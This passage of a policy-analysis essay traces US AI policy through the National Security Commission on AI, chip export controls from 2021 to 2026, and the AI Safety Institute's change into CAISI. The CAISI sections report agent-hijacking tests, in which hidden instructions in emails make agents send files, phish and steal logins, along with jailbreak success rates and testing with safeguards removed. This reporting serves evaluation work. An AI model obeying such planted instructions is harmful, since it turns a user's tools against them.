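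The commission's membership and its search for consensus may explain more. Scientists, executives and former defence officials could all support competition with China because it was a reason to fund research, buy more from technology companies and modernise the armed forces. Under Model III, the report would be a bargain among people with different stakes. It is equally possible that the commissioners agreed from the start, because the officials who appointed them chose people who shared their own view of the problem. A record of what each commissioner thought about China in 2018 would help distinguish these explanations.

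### If the commissioners were right about China

A simpler explanation is that the commissioners looked at the evidence and reached the correct conclusion. The Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it supported national champions such as Huawei and Baidu. It used AI to watch and repress the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China. A Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone that it said could carry out strikes autonomously. The United States also depended on foreign chips. The commission's draft cites a Defense Department estimate that only 8 percent of chip manufacturing would be in the United States by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s.

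These facts justify concern about China, and a panel with no ties to the military might well have shared it, but they do not show that the commissioners were right about the size of the threat. Qian found that Chinese models still trailed American ones in 2026. However, the commissioners had predicted that China would overtake the United States only if trends did not change, and American policy then changed, particularly on chips. The gap could mean that the commissioners overestimated China or that the government followed their advice in time.

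Spending little time on AGI in 2021 was also reasonable if the technology was decades away. Very few legislators were asking for rules on it, while cyber attacks and drones were already in use. The commissioners' views on China and AGI may therefore both have been sensible when they wrote the report.

This defence is weaker for what came later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI began to improve faster than the commissioners had expected. A group that had set AGI aside because it was distant now had reason to reconsider the danger of losing control. The Special Competitive Studies Project instead wrote that events since the commission's work had "only solidified our conviction" about AI and the contest with China. Its members may have been right about both, but faster progress apparently had not changed their view of the problem.

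## Chip export controls, 2021–2026

Developers train advanced AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American firms from selling China their most powerful AI chips and the machines it would need to make its own. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

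Former staff of the National Security Commission on AI helped design the chip export controls. The controls are a good test of Allison's models because the government kept rewriting them until late 2026 and several of the officials involved have explained what they wanted.

### The people behind the controls

In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars firms from supplying listed organisations with American technology without a licence. Suppliers got round this by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that lets Washington control goods made anywhere with American technology. A factory in Taiwan then needed American permission to make chips for Huawei.

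Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and thought Trump's officials had shown how to use it. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank run by Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had similar ideas. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking machines.

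By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. They and other former CSET staff worked across the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the White House science office. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that they had instructions to work on chipmaking machines before Biden took office. They then extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect. One from the Commerce Department said he and his colleagues took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

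### What the White House and Commerce wanted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export rules and issues licences. It could not settle the 2022 controls alone, because the Defense, Energy and State Departments also had a say. National Security Council (NSC) staff brought the four departments together, running what Allison calls the "action channel", the established process through which a government acts on an issue.

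The NSC staff wanted the largest possible lead over China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. President Biden told his team to keep the chip controls narrow ("use a scalpel") but to "go for the jugular" in competition with China generally.

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS at Commerce, had spent most of his career buying equipment for the armed forces. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he compared access to the best chips with having better radar than an enemy. He wanted to slow China's military use of AI, and he expected the controls to lose their value once China could make equally good chips. The maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit" predicts his views badly, because he thought like a defence official while running a Commerce bureau.

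Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, but officials waited while they tried to persuade Japan and the Netherlands, which also make chipmaking machines, to join. By summer they had reasons to hurry. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and in August China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with missile launches and naval manoeuvres around the island. That month officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China, and in October they published the full controls without waiting for the allies. By the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to follow.

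The accounts of 2022 describe coordination more than conflict. The clearest disagreement between the White House and Commerce came the next year, over which chips to restrict. Nvidia had responded to the controls by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800. Fortune (2023) explains that they exchanged data with other chips at just under the controls' limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House rejected this, and in October 2023 the government banned both chips.

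| Player | What they wanted, 2021–2023 | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and the NSC staff | The largest possible lead over China | A near-total stop on sales of top AI chips, tightened in 2023 |
| President Biden | Narrow chip controls within an aggressive technology policy | Controls that surprised analysts by their breadth |
| Alan Estevez, head of BIS | To slow Chinese military AI until China could make equal chips | The controls, and partial agreement from allies |
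| Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | Pressure on allies to match the rules, and a chip like the A800 for Nvidia to sell | The pressure on allies, but not the chip |
| American makers of chipmaking machines | Targeted rules | A great deal of continued business in China |
| Nvidia | No limit at all, according to a former Commerce official | A ban on its best chips and then on their replacements |

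The dispute fits Model III well. Commerce, which works with exporters, argued for a sale and lost because others controlled the decision process. But the evidence comes from anonymous former officials, most of whom had reason to describe the policy as firm. Krasner's emphasis on the president also explains the result, since the winning officials' position was closer to what Biden had said he wanted on technology and China.

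### Did the China coalition capture the concern about AGI?

At least one of the people behind the controls, Matheny, had a background in research on threats to humanity's survival. Controlling chips makes sense to someone who worries about advanced AI no matter who has it. Chips are easier to control than ideas, because a government can count them and very few factories in the world can make the best ones. Chip controls could slow down everyone, including a government's own companies, but the 2022 controls slowed only China.

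The order of events makes it unlikely that the China-competition coalition took over the concern about AGI from people who wanted something else. The CSET researchers called for chip controls before they entered government, and well before the Senate heard testimony about AGI. To the extent that AGI was one of their reasons, they chose to ally with the coalition and gave it one of its main policies. This reading fits Matheny best. It is harder to judge how much AGI mattered to the others, because someone who cared only about the Chinese army could have supported the same rule.

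The alliance had a drawback for members who feared losing control of AI. Officials defended the controls as a way to hold back China's armed forces, and the controls did not limit American developers. In 2025, Trump's advisers argued that selling some chips to China would help America win. Anyone who only wants to beat China can accept that argument if the facts support it. People who think enormous computing power is dangerous in any hands would still reject it, but the government had never defended the controls on those grounds.

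By 2026 Commerce was also applying export controls to an AI model. McGuire told ChinaTalk that June that the department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of the company's models, possibly including access by foreigners living in the United States. Much of the letter is still secret. As Model II would predict, an office faced with a new danger used the tool it already had, which restricts access by nationality. But the restriction McGuire described applied to foreigners in general, so it is weaker evidence of a focus on China than the chip rules.

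### The worldwide rule of January 2025

By late 2024, officials worried that China was getting chips through other countries. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. It sorted countries into tiers and made exceptions for trusted buyers. It also restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them could run the model.

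Estevez disliked parts of the rule but defended its method. A company that passed American checks, in a country with an American agreement, could buy more chips than it was likely to need. In return, it had to guard its data centres against hackers and intruders and control who used the chips remotely. These conditions would have made it harder to steal a dangerous model, so the rule served people worried about AI in general better than the 2022 controls did. But it did not limit what American companies could build at home.

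Michael Horowitz had contributed to the commission's work and later helped write the rule at the Defense Department. He said the difficulty was that having more American chips abroad would probably lead to more of them reaching China, while tighter restrictions would give Chinese companies more room to sell their own. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass".

Trump's advisers thought the rule went too far. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that it had to go for America to win the AI race. Five days later Commerce announced its end, but BIS only stopped enforcing it. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes industry confusion about which requirements still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS had to explain that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences even for chips used outside China, under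 an older rule from 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide, dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. The guide says the repeal also removed the control on "Super Intelligence" model weights, but this is the administration's new term for AI, and the old control did not specifically concern AGI.

### The H20 and the H200

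The second Trump administration at first went further than Biden had. In 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for that market. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and its rival AMD sell a similar chip in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded much like Nvidia's private talking points.

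By then the White House had dismantled much of the action channel that had produced the earlier rules. Trump dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology in April 2025, and the administration later closed the technology directorate. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sacks made many of the decisions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president directly.

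The administration also began to bargain with export controls. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip design software in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS staff had no part in drafting the restrictions. The administration lifted them in July, after China agreed to resume some rare earth sales.

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Estevez said it was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial, under which it expected to refuse a licence, with case-by-case review. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips and that a third party had tested the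 product in the United States. The government would take 25 percent.

Chinese companies may have influenced the terms of the sales. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee that Commerce had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions early in the year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese firms for comments, and Teter relayed their position in a call with American agencies. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (Straits Times, 2026), which relies on the committee's summary, notes that nobody has established whether Commerce changed anything as a result.

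Far fewer chips reached China than the companies had hoped. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent got approval for 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it as a military company since January 2025. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000.

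Beijing was reluctant too. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, from May 2026, reports that ten firms had permission to buy the chips but had received none, because the Chinese government had advised against it. Some deliveries followed, and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia then stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those the government had approved.

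### Denying chips or creating dependence

Two groups in Washington each claim to have the better way of beating China. One would deny China the best chips for as long as possible. It includes Estevez, McGuire, Khan and the Republicans who lead the House committees on China and on foreign affairs. The other, which includes Sacks and Nvidia, would sell American chips as widely as possible so that other countries depend on them. Sacks first made this case for countries other than China, and the sales of the H20 and H200 extended it to China.

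Those who want to keep China dependent on American chips say that a ban on sales gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips and lower its costs, while American firms lose revenue they could spend on research. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), the technology-policy think tank ITIF accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls excluding American firms from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

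Estevez answers that in one industry after another, China has learned a technology from foreigners, undercut them, and taken over the market. On this view, China would depend on American chips only until it could make its own. He adds that when a Chinese AI model runs on American chips, the result is a Chinese product. In 2025 Trump said he might allow a version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Khan replied that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy.

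The dispute is partly about how many chips China can make, and even Trump's officials disagreed on this. In June 2025, Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Soon afterwards, Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough to export.

The H200 sales offer some ambiguous evidence. Applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies could not get enough at home, which supports denial, but buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected their requests to be cut. Beijing's advice not to buy suggests that Chinese leaders also see dependence on American chips as a danger, which could mean either that dependence is worth creating or that China will prevent it.

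In the advocacy coalition framework, this could be a dispute over secondary beliefs within one coalition. Both groups want America to lead in AI, and Trump's officials said they would keep the most advanced chips out of China. But the groups also disagree about what winning means, which is closer to a policy core belief. One group thinks it means having the most powerful AI, and the other thinks it means that most of the world uses American technology.

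The first goal, denial, makes more sense if AGI is near, because a temporary lead in computing power could then decide the outcome, while the second makes more sense if AI will spread gradually like other technologies. Concern about AGI may therefore have survived inside the China-competition coalition as an argument for denying China computing power.

The groups were slow to split in public. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no large technology company proposed giving China access to the best American hardware (Phenomenal World, 2025). Within nine months the president had allowed exports of the H200 to China. One would not expect long-established coalitions to shift so quickly. Direct access to the president seems to have mattered more than building support in Congress, where leading members of both parties wanted tighter controls.

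### How the licensing backlog affected the outcome

After Trump agreed to the H20 sales, companies still needed licences from BIS. The agency had lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff to resignations and cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting programme. In 2023 it had taken an average of 38 days to answer an application. In August 2025 officials said the backlog was the worst in more than thirty years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. H20 licences were among those delayed.

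The delays continued into 2026. That August the US-China Business Council surveyed 31 American companies that sell to China, and 95 percent reported delays. Some had waited more than a year, although the bureau's policy sets a normal limit of 90 days. These companies want licences and may stress the worst cases, but people inside BIS described the same problem. One current and two former employees said that Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the bureau, personally screened every application out of fear of making the wrong decision. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) quotes the current employee, who could see "no good pattern or analysis" in what Kessler was looking for.

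Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blamed contradictory policy as well as the loss of staff. The White House wanted both to protect technology and to promote sales, and the bureau's leaders did not know which to put first. The backlog is an awkward case for Model II. Organisational weakness clearly changed what the government did, but the bureau had lost people who knew the routine, and the man in charge replaced it with his own judgement of each case.

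For a time, approving chip sales had some of the same effects as denying them. Nvidia said reviewing and licensing its H200 sales took more than half a year. The strict conditions and Beijing's advice also held sales down, so the backlog was only partly responsible.

Weak capacity had the opposite effect on enforcement, because it made smuggling easier. Estevez said the bureau had about 175 agents, too few to stop someone from shipping a chip made in Taiwan to a legal buyer and then smuggling it into China. He still doubted that smugglers could supply as many chips as China needed. He worried more about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the rules allowed.

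### The turn of November 2026

That gap closed in November 2026, during a scandal. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion that the Singapore company, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, had smuggled some of them to China. News outlets then reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive and alleged Chinese spy. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang lost his post, though *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 2 December, refers to his "reinstatement".

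The affair exposed a quarrel inside the government. On 13 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and pointed out that Commerce was responsible for the process. Bessent was a party to the quarrel, and Commerce had denied a report that he had confronted Lutnick about the company. In IBTimes UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026), a Republican senator who wanted both men to testify joked that he would ask them not to stab each other. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November.

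A week earlier, BIS had published a rule on remote access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than that of roughly 750 H200s. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with exceptions that mainly help American companies. Further restrictions cover chips that foreign factories make to Chinese designs. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

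Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS said the Treasury and the NSC had written the rule and directed its publication. The other departments had overruled Commerce on one threshold in 2023, and three years later they took over the drafting. The president and the bureau's leadership were the same as in January, when BIS had made it easier to sell the H200, so a change in who controlled the rulemaking explains the rule better than bureaucratic routine does. The scandal weakened Nvidia and Commerce, and their opponents took advantage of it.

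The January rule allowed BIS to license the H200, but by early December Nvidia was still not shipping it to China. Bessent had said on 20 November that he saw no need for further limits on older chips (Báo Quảng Ninh, *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*, 2026), but Congress wanted to go further. After eleven hours of questioning on 1 December, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

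Several bills would take some export decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can object to arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location. A similar effort failed a year earlier, when Congress dropped from the defence act a measure giving American buyers priority, after Huang met Trump. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Republican leaders now have a reason to act quickly, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

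### Could one national purpose explain it all?

If the government's only purpose throughout was to stay ahead of China in AI, the October 2022 controls are easy to explain. Officials acted before Chinese companies could buy the H100 and while China was still poor at making chips. Lawfare judged at the time that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right. The ban on the A800 and H800 a year later is also consistent with that purpose.

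The loosening can also be made to fit an unchanged purpose, since a government may change its policy when circumstances change. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials reportedly reasoned in 2025 that the bans had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. By selling the H200 and holding back Blackwell, the newer generation, they thought Washington could slow that effort and keep its lead.

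Estevez thinks an export control is useful until China can make something as good. China could not match the H200 when Trump allowed its sale there, and in June 2026 Estevez still thought it had not caught up. The sale therefore came too early if the aim was to deny China advanced chips, but it made sense if the aim was to keep China dependent on American ones, because Chinese companies would buy an American chip only if it was better than Huawei's. A rational government could have allowed the sale if it had changed its theory of how to stay ahead. Model I does not explain why the theory changed when it did, but the arrival of new advisers and Huang's access to Trump do.

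Other decisions fit a single purpose less well. The administration banned the H20 and allowed it again within months, took a share of the revenue, and lifted software controls in exchange for rare earths. Estevez, who opposed the H200 sales, pointed out that governments also give up things they value in arms control talks to get a better overall deal. A government that wanted both a lead in AI and a supply of rare earths could rationally have made all these decisions, but an analyst who explains them this way is adding the second goal after seeing the result.

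A measured response would also have tracked China's progress, but Trump loosened the controls in the year that began with DeepSeek's success. The tightening of November 2026 came after a scandal, though Chinese models had trailed American ones all year. Talk of a race stayed the same while the rules were both loosened and tightened. The rule changes tracked shifts in who had influence over the president more closely than changes in Chinese AI.

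### A simulated negotiation over the controls

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulated bargaining over the 2022 controls as part of *GPS-BENCH*, a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies. They used 13 language-model agents, each playing one party, such as the Chinese government, Nvidia or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Each agent had a record of its party's past actions, aims and red lines. The researchers used two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

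In one experiment, agents spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other, but they changed position in only 1 of 370 cases with DeepSeek and 13 of 390 with Qwen. Companies on both sides wanted to loosen the controls, while the two American political agents wanted to expand them.

In another experiment the agents could commit to joint projects, such as a shared factory or investment fund. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers required each agent to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The deals included a jointly verified class of weaker chips that China could buy, but none covered the most advanced chips.

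Le and colleagues caution that the difference between none and 37 came from the instruction, so it does not show that rivalry with China prevents cooperation. The models' training text also ran to about 2024, so it probably included accounts of the division that followed the controls. In one exchange, the American executive proposes to restrict the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed only in response to the controls. The chipmakers' agent then persuades it to compromise, whereas the real government banned both chips.

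The benchmark's other results give a further reason for doubt. The researchers also asked agents whether a policy would help or harm the party they played, and compared the answers with the historical record. The agents' predictions were worse when they held the kind of conversations that produce coalitions. In a test on 20 bills, agents scored 0.735 out of 1 when they answered alone and 0.65 when they tried to persuade and ally with each other.

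A simulated coalition also falls far short of an advocacy coalition, which has to coordinate for years. Because a single agent represented both the White House and the Commerce Department's BIS, the simulation could not have reproduced the argument that Commerce lost over the A800.

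## The AI Safety Institute and its change of mission

The Commerce Department, which wrote the chip rules, also housed the US AI Safety Institute, the closest thing to a government office devoted to the shared-risk framing. The department set up the institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute and told it to assess Chinese AI as well. Its staff kept testing models, so the institute can serve as a case study of whether an agency's routines survive a change of purpose.

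### An office built on an executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST several tasks on AI. NIST then asked the public for advice on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This gave people who worried about advanced AI a chance to advise the agency. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) came from IAPS, a think tank that studies the risks of the most advanced systems.

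The order was an instruction from a president to his own departments, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The institute stayed open, but no law set out its duties.

The institute was also small. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with an AI-written summary, puts the institute's first budget at $10 million and counts more than 280 members in the consortium that worked with it. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

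The institute could not require anyone to submit a model for testing, but Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with it in August 2024. NIST also lists a pre-release model test that the institute ran with its British counterpart, and a meeting in San Francisco that launched an international network of such institutes. China did not belong to the network. The nuclear arms controllers had met regularly with Soviet scientists, but the institute's foreign partners were mostly American allies.

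Three days before Trump took office, the institute published tests of a weakness in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A user might ask an agent to summarise his emails, one of which contains an instruction to send his files to a stranger. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the staff tried such attacks on an Anthropic model in a simulated workplace. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. New attacks that the staff and British testers designed for that model raised the figure to 81 percent. The page now credits the work to CAISI, the institute's later name.

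### The new list of duties

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept working with NIST's other AI programmes.

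| Task | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance for developers | Draft guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks | Kept, as guidelines on security and help with voluntary standards |
| Work with other countries | Joint tests with Britain and a network of safety institutes | Kept, with new duties to resist foreign rules that burden American companies and to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards |
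| Assessing foreign AI | No published evaluation of a Chinese model | Added: adversaries' capabilities, hidden flaws and foreign influence in their systems, how widely people use them, and the state of the competition |
| Safety as a stated purpose | In the institute's name | Dropped |

Loss of control is not among the examples of demonstrable risks. The words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, so it could still qualify, but a danger from systems that do not exist yet is hard to demonstrate.

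Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie was largely right about the testing of American models, but the government's stated reasons for it had changed, much as Carvao argued.

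The new name is weak evidence that the China-competition coalition had absorbed the institute, because Britain had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. The duty to measure the AI of "adversaries" is better evidence, because it gives the institute work based on the coalition's definition of the problem.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September. The staff compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that they had built with universities and other agencies.

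NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- **Performance.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
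- **Hijacking.** Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.
- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
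- **Adoption.** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

The institute's earlier work on agent hijacking served its new mission. When CAISI tested DeepSeek in a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran harmful software and stole login details. The staff had added very similar tasks to their test suite before the change of mission, and CAISI presented the DeepSeek result as part of the same line of work. The tests had helped developers everywhere find a weakness in an American model in January 2025, and in September Lutnick used them to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

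His use of the results does not make them wrong. A company that gives an agent access to its email has good reason to care about hijacking, wherever the model comes from. The political test is more one-sided. It counted only one government's narratives, so repeating another government's propaganda would not have hurt a model's score.

### Measuring the gap in months

By 2026 the centre was estimating how far China lagged behind, with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

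p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The staff estimated abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then put the models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

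On this measure CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because its staff had chosen their benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which developers could not easily have trained on.

Some of the results gave less support to Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks where the staff compared costs. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another Chinese model matched an American one released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks it matched one released only four months earlier. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but its safeguards were weaker in other ways. It never refused to help build a working cyber attack,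 and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

A government would need information like these estimates to respond proportionately to China, but the estimates have limits. The staff switched off some of the American models' safeguards to test the most the models could do, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. The gap is also measured in months of past progress, which gives little idea of how soon China could close it.

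### More work and little influence

The centre kept gaining duties. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, evaluate AI tools. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new instructions and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

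The U.S. center's funding did not keep up. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

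In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

That June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. But the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, after the reported halt. The administration may have restricted mainly reports on American models, but one exception isn't enough to establish that.

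The centre had little say in the most important decision about a model that year, when Commerce restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested one of them only days before. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the test results seem to have made little difference.

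After Trump's order on terminology, the centre became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists much the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Two former officials then told Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre attention and money.

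One piece of the centre's work that autumn came close to the original concern about shared risk. NIST announced guidance from the centre on preparing for and responding to incidents while companies train and evaluate AI systems. An incident at that stage can involve a system that nobody has released or misused. The subject had reached the centre through existing incident-response practices, which organisations already used for problems such as cyber attacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes an instruction in the AI Action Plan to add AI to those practices.

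### Routine or a new president

Much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements, pre-release testing and cooperation with Britain, outlasted its original purpose, as Model II would predict. But Lutnick had kept most of these tasks in his list of the institute's duties, so the staff may have continued them because he told them to.

The way the staff did the work is better evidence that they were following routine. Nobody needed to order them to reuse the hijacking tests, because they already knew how to run them. They also published results that showed Chinese models doing well on cost or security, although these were of little use to a secretary who wanted to show that American AI dominated. Scientific habits at NIST probably explain why they published them.

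The staff had no established routine for other parts of the work, counting downloads of Chinese models and testing for Communist Party narratives, but they were publishing on both within four months of Lutnick's announcement. Krasner would expect this when a president and his commerce secretary want something and pay attention. His argument also explains the removal of Burns and the halt to publication, which broke with the centre's routine.

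New orders explain the centre's purpose, and routine explains much of how it worked. Bargaining among officials most helps explain the Mythos and Fable episode, in which the centre had knowledge but no strong position in the official decision-making process.

The case fits the advocacy coalition framework less well, because the China framing seems to have reached the centre through instructions from above rather than through staff from the China network. Christiano and Burns came from AI companies and had worked on AI safety. Two people are a small sample, but their former contacts do not seem to explain the change of mission.

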